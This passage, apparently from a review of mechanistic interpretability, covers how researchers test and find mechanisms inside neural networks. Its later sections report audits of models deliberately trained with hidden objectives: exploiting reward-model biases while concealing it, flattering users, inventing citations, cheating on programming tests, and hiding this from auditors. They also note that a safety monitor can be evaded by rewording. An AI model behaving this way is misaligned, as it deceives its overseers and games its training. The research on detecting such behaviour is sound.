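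Data can have symmetries too. Language models represent the months as points on a circle. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derived this from word counts. They found that how often two months appear near each other in text depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. A table of these frequencies therefore has the same pattern in every row, shifted by one place each time. Simple word-embedding models, which assign each word a list of numbers based on such frequencies, learn the table's strongest patterns, which are waves for a table of this form. The slowest wave has the largest amplitude, so the months lie roughly on a circle, with faster waves adding ripples. For a sequence with two ends, such as historical years, the same mathematics gives an open curve.

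The predicted shapes closely matched both the activations of a large language model and embeddings trained on Wikipedia, although the proof covers only the embeddings. The months still formed a circle after Karkada and colleagues deleted every sentence that mentioned two months. They explain that the use of many other words varies with the time of year, so those words still carry information about where each month belongs.

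This derivation depends almost entirely on the added premises. How often "June" appears near "July" determines the shape, but a description of what a language model ought to do would hardly mention it. If a model were trained on text without this pattern, the derivation would give no reason to expect a circle, even if the model were asked to do exactly the same things.

### Building the weights first

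Another way to predict a mechanism is to construct it by hand and check whether training produces it. In 2023, Johannes von Oswald and colleagues did this in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. Their network receives pairs of numbers (x, y) that follow a rule y = wx with unknown w, and has to give the y for a new x.

An ordinary way to estimate w is to start from zero and take one step of gradient descent, the weight-adjusting method that also trains networks. With step size η, one step gives w = η(x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + …), and so the prediction for a new input x is

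η(x₁y₁x + x₂y₂x + …).

Von Oswald and colleagues noticed that a simplified attention layer can compute exactly this sum. The layer multiplies the new input by each earlier one, which gives x₁x, x₂x and so on, then adds up the earlier y values weighted by these products. For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the new input 3, the sum is 6 + 24 = 30. With a step size of 0.2, the prediction is 6, which is correct.

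They then trained such layers on many of these problems. The trained layers behaved almost exactly like the constructed one, and in some cases the weights also matched. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent, apparently because they had learned an improved version of it. The prediction depended on removing a standard nonlinear step from attention, presenting each x and y together, and training on simple linear problems. The prediction was a hypothesis about what training would find, because other methods, such as solving for w directly, would also produce the required behaviour.

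The construction does not extend easily to real language models. *Do Pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, by Lingfeng Shen, Aayush Mishra and Daniel Khashabi, argues that the hand-built weights have properties that those of real models lack. It also points out that a gradient step using all the examples at once gives the same result in any order, but language models' answers change when the examples in a prompt are reordered. In the paper's tests on a language model with 7 billion parameters, in-context learning and gradient descent had different effects on the output.

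### Predicting errors from the training objective

The training task can also help predict where a network will go wrong. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues argued for considering the problem a language model was trained to solve, which is predicting the next word of internet text. They reasoned that such a model would do better when the correct answer was a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood should not matter.

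In a simple shift cipher, each letter stands for another a fixed number of places along in the alphabet, so the same procedure decodes every message. But GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one. The specification "decode the message" gives no reason to expect this difference.

In 2024 McCoy and colleagues repeated the tests with o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers. It did much better than earlier models, especially on unusual versions of familiar tasks, but it still did better when the answer was probable than when it was improbable. The models of late 2026 are far more capable, so the old scores don't show how well they would do. The prediction that models do better on probable answers is more likely to last, though extra training on reasoning is a reason to expect a smaller gap, because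 it changes the problem the model is trained to solve.

This argument predicts behaviour but, unlike the belief-state work, not internal structure. Several mechanisms could favour probable answers. A network might decode the message correctly and then change the result to more familiar wording, or it might guess from a few recognisable letters without decoding the message at all.

### A mechanics of learning

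Each result so far relies on a special setting. Simon and colleagues expect a more general theory. They call it *learning mechanics*, by analogy with classical mechanics, which predicts motion from forces. They want it to be the physics of deep learning, with interpretability as the biology.

Their case rests on five kinds of progress. Researchers can work out exactly how some simplified networks learn, such as those with no nonlinear step. Other problems become tractable when networks are treated as infinitely wide or deep. Simple formulas describe how a network's loss falls with more data and computing power. Theorists have worked out the separate effects of some training settings, such as the size of each weight adjustment. Finally, different networks often develop similar representations, which suggests common causes.

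This is good evidence that a theory of some aspects of learning is possible. It is weaker evidence that the theory would explain particular mechanisms, because it would mainly describe broad statistics. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that theory still plays little part in the daily practice of deep learning, and they say the main obstacle is complexity. The work on belief states and months needed a simple description of the data, and nobody has one for the training data as a whole.

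Such a theory would start from the architecture, data, loss and weight-update rule, not from the behaviour that developers want. Most successful predictions of internal structure also start from the training task. For example, the predicted belief states are those of an ideal predictor of the training sequences, and the prediction that months form a circle comes from word frequencies. Shai and colleagues expect a model trained on text by many people to infer from context what kind of person wrote the text it is reading. Recognising a writer who gets facts wrong, and continuing with further mistakes, helps the model predict the next word, but developers of an assistant want true answers, so they train the model further. This changes the data and the loss, so the prediction has to be derived again.

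The difference between predicting structure from the training data and predicting it from the intended behaviour matters most when something has gone wrong. Suppose developers want a network that returns the larger of x and y, but an error in preparing the data has replaced every answer above 100 with 100. A ReLU network that fits this data needs a change in slope where x = y and another where the larger number reaches 100. Someone can predict both changes from the data, but will miss the second, which makes the network faulty, if they work only from "return the larger of x and y".

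## How is a mechanism suggested by the specification tested inside a network?

A specification can suggest a mechanism, but a network could meet the specification in another way. Von Oswald and colleagues wrote down weights that would carry out such a mechanism. Researchers seldom know enough to do this, but they can usually write an algorithm that meets the specification. They then look for the algorithm's intermediate quantities in the network's activations, change those activations, and check whether the output responds as the algorithm predicts.

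### Swapping a value between two runs

Suppose a network has to add three numbers, a, b and c. One candidate algorithm first computes S = a + b and then returns S + c. The specification does not determine whether the network adds in this order, or in stages at all.

An *interchange intervention* tests the candidate by moving a value from one run to another. For example, the base input could be (2, 3, 1) and the source input (4, 6, 2). In the algorithm, S is then 5 for the base and 10 for the source. Running the algorithm on the base with S replaced by 10 gives 10 + 1 = 11, which differs from both ordinary answers, 6 and 12. The researcher then uses activation patching to make the same swap in the network activations that supposedly hold S, and checks whether the output is 11.

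Networks D and E each have two hidden units, u and v, and output u + v. In D, u = a + b and v = c. In E, u = a and v = b + c. Both always return the right sum, because the inputs are never negative and so the ReLU step changes nothing.

| Network | Activations replaced | Output |
|---|---|---|
| D | u | 10 + 1 = 11 |
| E | u | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| E | v | 2 + 8 = 10 |
| E | u and v | 4 + 8 = 12 |

Only D behaves as the algorithm predicts. But a single swap can agree by luck. If the source were (4, 6, 3), the algorithm would still predict 11, and replacing v in E would give 2 + 9 = 11. Researchers therefore repeat the test on many pairs of inputs and report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, or IIA:

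IIA = share of base–source pairs for which the network and the algorithm give the same output after the swap.

If the inputs are all the digits from 0 to 9, D scores 100% and E scores at most 10%, whichever activations researchers replace. For larger tasks, researchers can test only a sample of the pairs, so the IIA is an estimate. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes statistical guarantees for such estimates that stay valid no matter when testing stops.

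### Causal abstraction

This test is based on *causal abstraction*, a theory that Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues set out in full in *Causal Abstraction* (2025). They treat both the network and the algorithm as causal models, meaning sets of variables with a rule for computing each variable from the others. An *alignment* assigns each variable X of the algorithm a group of activations and a function that translates those activations into a value of X. The groups do not overlap, and the alignment ignores any activations outside them.

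Let τ be the translation of a whole state of the network into a state of the algorithm. For an intervention i that sets some of the aligned groups of activations, let ω(i) be the matching intervention on the algorithm. The algorithm is a *constructive abstraction* of the network if, for every such i,

τ(state of the network after i) = state of the algorithm after ω(i).

An algorithm is an exact abstraction of a network if intervening on the network and translating the result gives the same result as translating the intervention and applying it to the algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is a graded version of this all-or-nothing condition that compares only the outputs.

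The requirement is much stricter than agreement on ordinary inputs. Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a network almost identical to network C, which returns the larger of two positive numbers by computing

½[ReLU(x + y) + ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x)].

They simplify it in steps to an algorithm that stores a single bit, 1 if x is at least as large as y and 0 otherwise, and then returns x if the bit is 1 and y if it is 0. This algorithm gives the right answer on every input, but the last step of the simplification does not meet their own definition. In one counterexample, the base input is x = 3, y = 5 and the source input is x = 9, y = 2. Replacing the network's two difference units with their source values, 7 and 0, makes it return ½(8 + 7 + 0) = 7.5. Setting the algorithm's bit to its source value, 1, makes it return the base value of x, which is 3. The network uses the size of the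 difference as well as its sign, which only an intervention reveals.

### Finding a variable spread over several units

A trained network may not give a variable units of its own. Let network F add three numbers with the units

u = 3(a + b) + 4c and v = 4(a + b) − 3c,

and the output (7u + v)/25. For the base (2, 3, 1), u = 19 and v = 17, and for the source (4, 6, 2), u = 38 and v = 34. Replacing u alone gives 11.32 and replacing v alone gives 6.68, so a researcher who tried one unit at a time would reject the algorithm.

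However, 3u + 4v is always 25(a + b), and 4u − 3v is always 25c. These are the same two activations measured along tilted axes. Taking 3u + 4v from the source and keeping 4u − 3v from the base gives u = 34, v = 37 and an output of 11, as predicted.

*Distributed alignment search*, introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), finds such axes automatically instead of trying out alignments one by one. The method multiplies the activations by a rotation matrix R, swaps some of the rotated coordinates between the two runs, and rotates back. Gradient descent adjusts R, but not the network's weights, to bring the output after each swap as close as possible to what the algorithm predicts.

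One early test used a task from the study of animal and infant reasoning. The network is given two pairs of objects and must classify whether the pairs share the same relation, meaning that the objects are equal in both pairs or different in both. Some psychologists had argued that neural networks could not generalise in the right way on tasks like this. The obvious algorithm checks whether the objects in each pair are equal, then compares the two results. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, researchers could not find this algorithm by assigning whole units to its variables, but they found it with 100% interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) after rotating the network's activation space.

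### Price judgments in Alpaca

In *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), Wu, Geiger and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, which was small even then. They gave Alpaca the price of an item and told it to say yes only if the price was between two given amounts, such as $1.30 and $8.55. It answered correctly 85% of the time. Wu and colleagues wrote four algorithms that would each solve the task perfectly, and extended the search so that it also learned how many coordinates each variable needs.

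| Candidate algorithm | Variables tested | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Is the price above the lower limit? | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | Is it above the lower limit? Is it below the upper limit? | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint distance | The midpoint of the two limits | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | The pair of limits, stored together | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

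The two boundary checks score clearly higher than the other two algorithms, though those also beat their baselines. Each score is the best over many layers and positions in the text, which inflates all four. The two boundary checks are compatible, since the first describes half of what the second describes.

The stronger evidence comes from testing the learned rotation in new situations. Wu and colleagues trained it on the range $5.49 to $8.49 and then tested it on $2.51 to $5.51, where the IIA was 0.95. The IIA was 0.83 both when they put irrelevant text before the instructions and when the model had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". They also ran the search on a network of the same design with random weights, which could not do the task. Some alignments in that network reached 69%, about the score from always giving the most frequent answer, but these fell to 0% in the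 new situations.

### Newer applications

Recent studies have used the method on subtler tasks, and they do not always support the mechanism that the specification most readily suggests. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) tested whether models compare quantities such as 3 kilometres and 500 metres using separate cues for the difference in numbers and the difference in units, rather than converting both to the same unit as a person probably would. A separate analysis with a surrogate model had suggested these cues, and swapping them steered the models' decisions. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) concludes that the language model Llama reasons about cyclic concepts using ordinary base-10 addition, whereas the small networks that Nanda and colleagues studied did their cyclic addition on circles.

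Some mechanisms suggested by a specification fail the test. The school method for arithmetic passes a carry from one column to the next, so we might expect a network that does arithmetic to hold the carry somewhere. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) looked for it in two versions of a model, using pairs of four-digit problems that differed in the carry into one column. On new problems, swapping the supposed carry changed the answer as predicted in only 1.6% of cases for one version and 12.5% for the other. The scores were almost as low on the problems used to choose the intervention, so overfitting alone doesn't explain the failure. The models may have no separate carry, but a negative result can't establish this, because the carry might be elsewhere or in a form that no rotation can isolate.

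### Causal scrubbing

In an interchange intervention, researchers change a variable and predict the new output. They can also make changes that should not affect the output. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) turns this idea into a general test. If the hypothesis is that a unit represents a + b, researchers can replace its activation with its activation on any other input that has the same a + b. If the hypothesis gives some part of the network no role, they can replace that part's activation with its activation on any input. The procedure makes all the replacements the hypothesis permits, choosing the other inputs at random, and measures how much of the network's performance remains.

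For example, suppose someone claims that u holds a + b in network E, when it actually holds a. If the claim were true, replacing u's value on the input (2, 3, 1) with its value from (1, 4, 1) would leave the output unchanged, because 1 + 4 = 2 + 3. But the output drops from 6 to 5, so the claim is wrong.

Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that decides whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. The researchers hypothesised that two of its attention components check that there are equally many opening and closing parentheses and that the sequence starts with an opening one, while a third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. These checks are close to a definition of "balanced". On a scale where 100% is the original network's loss and 0% is the loss with shuffled labels, the hypothesis preserved 84% or 88% of performance with details added about how some of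 the components get their information, and 72% with all the details included. A more specific hypothesis permits more replacements, so it has more chances to fail.

The researchers also studied *induction*, in which a language model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text predicts B after the next A. A simple account of the mechanism recovered only 35% of performance. An expanded account, which allowed information to flow along several further paths, recovered 86%.

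A false hypothesis can still pass scrubbing. Scrubbing can't distinguish between two features that always occur together in the data. It can also miss a component that suppresses a heuristic when the heuristic doesn't apply. If the heuristic works on the test inputs, removing the component improves performance, which can hide what the hypothesis leaves out.

In a later review, Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, wrote that the method's main contribution was negative, in that it helped convince the team to stop interpretability research. Shlegeris thought nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a network beyond toy size. The method has done better on toy networks, and another researcher replied that the explanations of modular arithmetic had held up well.

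### Checking the steps as well as the output

Both tests judge an explanation by its effect on the output. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, also require the intermediate steps to match. They borrow an idea from program analysis and ask for two translations at each step, α from activations to readable symbols and γ from symbols back to activations. An explanation is then a readable program with as many steps as the network, and it must satisfy four axioms on all but a small fraction ε of inputs:

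- **Prefix equivalence:** after any number of steps, α turns the network's activations into the symbols that the program has computed from the input.
- **Component equivalence:** the same holds for each step alone, when the program starts from the network's own previous state.
- **Prefix replaceability:** running the program for the first steps and using γ to hand over to the network leaves the output unchanged.
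- **Component replaceability:** the same holds when the program replaces only one step.

The prefix axioms are there because small errors in single steps can build up.

Palumbo and colleagues trained a two-block transformer to decide whether a logical formula is *satisfiable*, meaning that some assignment of true and false to its variables makes the whole formula true. Each formula has up to five variables and ten clauses, such as "x₀ or not x₁", which must all be true at once. The network was right 99.76% of the time. Its first block groups the symbols into clauses. In the second block, each of 34 units responds to formulas that particular assignments make true, and the network answers "satisfiable" if any of these units is strongly active. The network therefore works by brute force, which is feasible because five variables allow only 32 assignments. Computer scientists know much faster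 methods for large formulas of this kind.

The case also shows why the intermediate steps need checking. Palumbo and colleagues had two descriptions of the 34 units. The simple one lists, for each unit, the choices that activate it, while the other uses decision trees, which can also express that some choices make a unit less active. Their error rates were:

| Description of the units | Wrong about which units are active | Changes the output when substituted |
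|---|---|---|
| Simple lists | 30.9% | 0.29% |
| Decision trees | 18.2% | 1.28% |

The simple lists describe the inside of the network worse, but a researcher who measured only outputs would have chosen them because they preserve the output better.

The test result also depends on what counts as a match. Palumbo and colleagues rechecked the circular explanation of addition modulo 113. The explanation matched on every test input when they treated two intermediate states as equal if the difference between them had no later effect. It failed on essentially all of the inputs when they compared the values of the second step rounded to one decimal place. The explanation captured the differences that affect the answer, but not everything the network computes along the way.

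### The objection that anything can be matched to anything

Rotation is a choice. Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction forbids a more complicated map between activations and variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if every reversible map is allowed, any network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm that solves it. The theorem has five assumptions:

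1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
2. No layer loses information about the input, so different inputs always produce different activations.
3. At every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and units to place the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit per layer to spare.
5. The network solves the task.

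The three-number sum illustrates the idea of the proof. Since the activations determine the whole input, a complicated enough map can recover a, b and c, compute a + b itself, and store the result in a separate coordinate. The researcher replaces that coordinate with the value 10 from the source and leaves the rest of the base (2, 3, 1) in place. No ordinary run combines a = 2 and b = 3 with a sum of 10, so the reversed map is free to return any activations that make the network output 11. The IIA is then 100%, even if the network never adds a to b separately, because the map has done the addition.

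Sutter and colleagues showed that the problem also arises in practice. One of their tasks was to continue sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". Their algorithm has a single variable, which records the order of the names. They used reversible neural networks as maps and tested language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. With a powerful enough map, the algorithm perfectly matched models with random weights. It also matched small trained models that had never learned the task, so in practice the match did not require the fifth assumption.

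The more powerful maps also weakened conclusions about where the network stores variables. On the task with two pairs of objects, rotations recovered the equality variables well in the first layers and badly in the third, which seems to show that the network stores them in the first layers. With the more powerful maps, this difference disappeared.

### Replies to the objection

The theorem no longer applies if researchers allow only rotations or other linear maps. In the experiments with names, linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the largest model was fully trained, and the match improved roughly in step with the model's performance. But the restriction is justified only if networks store variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* accepts that a system implements an algorithm only relative to a class of permitted maps. In 2025 it reported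 no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, though small recurrent networks do. Sutter and colleagues interpret the evidence differently and think that language models encode some concepts non-linearly. Researchers might miss such a variable if they use only linear maps, but with no restriction they would find whatever they looked for.

Testing on new inputs is a more practical safeguard. By the theorem, a perfect map exists, but it may not be learnable from limited data or work on other inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, the IIA was low. New sentences with familiar names were not enough to expose the problem, so the test inputs have to differ in kind from the training inputs, as in Wu and colleagues' tests on Alpaca. Another safeguard is to check whether the same method finds something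 that shouldn't be there. For each intervention, *Causal Drawbridges* (2026), a study of syntax, also learns a control from the same sentence pairs with the labels flipped.

Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, November 2026) showed that a linear map can join two unrelated directions in a network so that they look like one variable. One direction differs between inputs but doesn't affect the output, and the other does affect it.

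Network G, which also adds three numbers, shows how this can happen. Its unit u adds a, b and c in a single step, and the output is u. A second unit, v = a + b − c, is not connected to the output, so deleting it would not change the output. Half of u + v is a + b, and half of u − v is c. Suppose a researcher runs G on the base input (2, 3, 1), replaces u + v with its value from the source input (4, 6, 2), and leaves u − v unchanged. Then u becomes 10 + 1 = 11, which matches the algorithm's result, and the same happens for every pair of inputs. The test would fail without v, but with v present, G scores 100% for an algorithm that adds in two stages, even though G adds in one.

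Sutter, Yao and colleagues found such *parasite features* in pretrained language models on two-digit addition and grammatical agreement. Their definition requires the two directions to be causally independent when the network runs normally, and they concede that independence is hard to define. They conclude that passing the intervention test is necessary for a faithful feature but not sufficient.

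Checking internal steps alone doesn't remove the difficulty, because Palumbo and colleagues leave the choice of α and γ to the researcher. If α could be any function, it could perform the algorithm's computation itself, as Sutter and colleagues' maps do.

### What a passed test establishes

A high score on new kinds of input shows that certain activations control the output in the way the algorithm predicts, at least for the swaps tested. Behaviour alone can't show this, since networks D and E give identical answers. The result is also useful in practice, because someone who knows which activations to change can predict the effect. But a high score doesn't show that the network relies on those activations in the same way when nobody intervenes, as network G demonstrates. It also doesn't rule out rival explanations that would pass the same test. Wu and colleagues say that an IIA of 100% would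 identify a correct causal structure, but perhaps not the only one.

A candidate taken from the specification has a further weakness, which is that it never makes mistakes. Alpaca gave wrong answers 15% of the time, and an algorithm that always answers correctly can't explain them. On the inputs that Alpaca got wrong, the two-boundary algorithm still predicted the effect of 71% of swaps, which suggests that the model was using the same mechanism and narrowly missing. To explain the errors themselves, researchers have to change the algorithm until it makes them too, or combine several algorithms into a more accurate description, as *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes. (Developers can also work in the other direction and train a network to match an algorithm.)

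A passed test also doesn't show that the network meets its specification. The faulty network that computes y + ReLU(x − y) − ReLU(x − y − 100) goes wrong only when x is more than 100 above y. If a researcher tests the algorithm "start with y and add any amount by which x exceeds it" using only numbers between 0 and 100, every swap of ReLU(x − y) gives the predicted output, so the IIA is 100%. The second unit is zero throughout, so the test gives the researcher no reason to examine it.

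## What do explanations built without a specification find, and how faithful are they?

The main argument for building explanations independently of the specification is that if researchers begin by assuming a network does what its developers intended, their explanation can't show that it does something else. The faulty network that passes every test on numbers between 0 and 100 illustrates this problem.

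One reply is that researchers test the hypothesis and it can fail, as it did when researchers looked for a carry in a language model's arithmetic. However, a test covers only the behaviour that the hypothesis mentions. Suppose an assistant gives recipes that work, as its developers require, but also adds chocolate wherever it can. Researchers could confirm a hypothesis about how it chooses cooking times without finding the part that adds chocolate.

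Causal scrubbing partly addresses this, because it also replaces activations in the parts of the network that have no role in the hypothesis. It still would not detect the faulty network's second unit, because that unit's activation is zero throughout the tested range.

Researchers looking for unintended behaviour therefore often break a network's activity into features without deciding beforehand what the features should be, and then find out what each one responds to.

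### Learning features from activations

Single units are hard to interpret, so researchers train a *replacement network*, a more readable network that imitates part of the original, and interpret that instead. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) describes the two main kinds used on language models.

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each word fragment in the text, called the residual stream, and each block of the network adds to it twice. If H stands for the lists at all positions, then

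H′ = H + Attention(H)

H_next = H′ + MLP(H′)

The MLP is a layer of ordinary units that, unlike attention, works on each position separately. It is harder to interpret than attention.

A *sparse autoencoder* tries to reproduce the residual stream h at one position:

SAE(h) = W_dec · φ(W_enc · h + b_enc) + b_dec ≈ h

Here φ is ReLU or a similar function. The hidden layer is much wider than h, and each of its units is one feature. Training penalises both reproduction errors and active features, so only a few features are active for any one input. A *transcoder* has the same form but learns to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input. It therefore describes a step in the computation, while a sparse autoencoder describes what the stream contains at one point.

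For example, suppose a stream of two numbers (u, v) represents three concepts as (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). The number u responds to both the first and the third. A sparse autoencoder can separate them with the features

f₁ = ReLU(u), f₂ = ReLU(v), f₃ = ReLU(−(u + v)/2)

and reproduce the stream as f₁·(1, 0) + f₂·(0, 1) + f₃·(−1, −1). Each concept alone activates exactly one feature, and the reproduction is perfect. If the first and third concepts occur together, the stream is (0, −1). The autoencoder then gives f₃ = ½ and the others zero, so it misses the first concept and reproduces the stream as (−½, −½).

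To label a feature, researchers collect inputs that activate it and have a language model summarise what those inputs have in common. The label describes when the feature is active, but may not describe what the network uses it for.

None of these steps needs a specification, but the result depends on the training data. If the third concept never occurred in that data, an autoencoder with only f₁ and f₂ would reproduce the data perfectly. Given (−1, −1), it would show no active features. A method that learns from examples can therefore miss unusual behaviour that the examples don't include, just as a test can.

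### From features to circuits

To find out how features produce an answer, researchers can trace a circuit through them. Ladner and Althoff note that methods for tracing circuits in the original network don't yet scale to the largest language models. Researchers therefore put replacement networks in the model and trace the circuit through the modified version. They use gradients to estimate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. They can also correct the replacement to match the model exactly, but each correction applies to only one input.

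Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) used features to help explain a model's wrong answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when a sentence before each question suggested that the user would use the answer to do harm. The researchers found that features for detecting harm interacted with a refusal feature, and that this interaction reduced the model's attention to the correct option. When they pushed activity away from that refusal feature alone, accuracy rose to 93%.

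Researchers can find this mechanism without a specification, and one such as "choose the correct option" would probably not have led them to it. But they need a specification to judge whether the behaviour is a fault, because the explanation alone doesn't show this. The developers may want the model to withhold dangerous information, and they may or may not accept a false answer as a way of doing so.

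### Translating activations into text

Sparse autoencoders and circuit diagrams still take considerable work to interpret, a drawback that Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives as background to a newer method. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. The *verbaliser* V receives one activation h and writes a description of under 500 word fragments. The *reconstructor* R receives only the description and tries to recover h. Training reduces the average of

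‖h − R(V(h))‖²

The trained pairs recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. This formula does not require the description to be true or even readable. To keep it readable, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by another model. Without that step, the descriptions in some early runs became garbled even as the reconstruction improved.

The method helped explain a fault in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation, the descriptions kept mentioning Russian long before the model replied in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they later found such examples. They doubt that they would have thought of a specific question that led to the same observation.

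In another case, they gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. A circuit diagram supported this, since features for "ends with 91" were active from the original problem onwards and outweighed a feature for the tool's result.

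The descriptions also contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, they might include a specific source that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than specifics, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at neighbouring positions. They could establish this only for claims about the input text, which anyone can check. It is less clear how far these patterns hold for claims about what the model is computing.

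The describing model may also add knowledge of its own. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two older methods on questions such as which currency a country uses. With a Llama model, the better method was 64% accurate using the activations, and the same model was 64% accurate using the text alone. When the describing model had learned facts that the studied model hadn't, it often included them in its answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that their verbaliser could also infer more than an activation contains.

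The Jacobian lens leaves less room for fabrication than the verbaliser because it is simpler. It uses a single linear map at each layer to read out the concepts represented there, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports on improving it. Neither method gives the algorithm that connects one activation to the next, so both leave much of the mechanism unexplained.

### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

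Researchers can test whether these methods find unintended behaviour by deliberately training a model to have some. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to have a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. The objective concerned *reward models*, networks that score a language model's answers during training. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the audited model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that did whatever it expected a reward model to score highly.

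Marks and colleagues planted the objective in two stages. They first trained the model on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, including a preference for chocolate in recipes and an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

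*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Their success is only limited evidence that looking inside networks helps, because earlier audits of this model, according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, depended crucially on access to its training data. In one later audit, AI agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on data that included the invented documents, but failed with one trained without them. The successful autoencoder may have worked largely as a way to search the training data.

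Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore repeated the audit with tools trained only on general data. The auditors were again AI agents, and to succeed they had to establish that the model treated its habits as known biases of reward models. Agents with the verbaliser sometimes succeeded without seeing any of the audited model's training data. Typically, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read a description that labelled this as a known reward-model bias. The sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help. It had features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for their common cause.

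Most attempts still failed: *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026) reports a success rate of 12% to 15%, four to five times that of the baselines. The verbaliser also had an advantage because it started as a copy of the audited model and so had already learned the content of the invented documents. The choice of layer mattered too, since descriptions from a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from activations, although they checked the grader against their own verdicts on 22 reports.

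### What internal evidence adds to behavioural evidence

An auditor can discover the chocolate habit just by asking for recipes. In this audit, the verbaliser didn't significantly increase the number of habits that agents found, but it helped them connect a habit they had already seen to its cause, which the recipes alone don't reveal.

Sheshadri and colleagues compared the two kinds of evidence more broadly. They built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or inventing citations, and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. When the agent could only hold ordinary conversations with the model, its guesses included the right behaviour in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58.0% with the best additional tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the audited model to continue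 as plain text. Tools that read or changed activations were all less effective.

Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, but they helped a lot with one model, which was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with conversation alone and in 8 of 16 when it also had the autoencoder's features, because features about governance led it to ask about AI policy. Two of the prompting tools did better still, succeeding in 15 of 16 runs.

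In another case, the model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the given tests. The autoencoder found features related to competitive programming, but the agent didn't use this clue and went on asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis against the evidence is easy but thinking of the right one is hard. This is a reason not to rely only on bottom-up methods, since an investigator still has to interpret the features. A specification, or a list of ways models have broken one before, can help the investigator decide what to look for.

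The comparison may give different results for other models. Sheshadri and colleagues deliberately trained each behaviour into their models, which may make it easier to find than one that emerges gradually. The prompting tools also relied on the models revealing signs of the behaviour in their text. On the hardest models to audit, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

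### Plausible explanations of random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. These were false positives, which arose because the analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has a similar problem. Sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks with random weights.

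Ladner and Althoff cite two findings about sparse autoencoders. Automatic scoring rated feature labels from random networks about as highly as those from trained networks, and autoencoders trained on the same network with the same data learned different features. A readable label is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the corresponding concept. Comparison with a random network, or an intervention like the one on the refusal feature, is a better test.

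### How features change when the wording changes

Ladner and Althoff tested whether features stay the same when someone rewords a sentence but keeps its meaning. In their opening example, the strongest features on the original sentence concern growing a pathogen, but after a slight rewording they concern workplace culture. A safety monitor that relied on these features would have blocked the first version and allowed the second.

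To measure the change, they compared the 20 strongest features before and after rewording:

overlap = number of features in both lists ÷ number of features in either list

If 14 of the 20 features stay the same, the two lists together contain 26 different features, so the overlap is 14/26, or 0.54. The experiments covered minor, medium and major rewording on models from five families.

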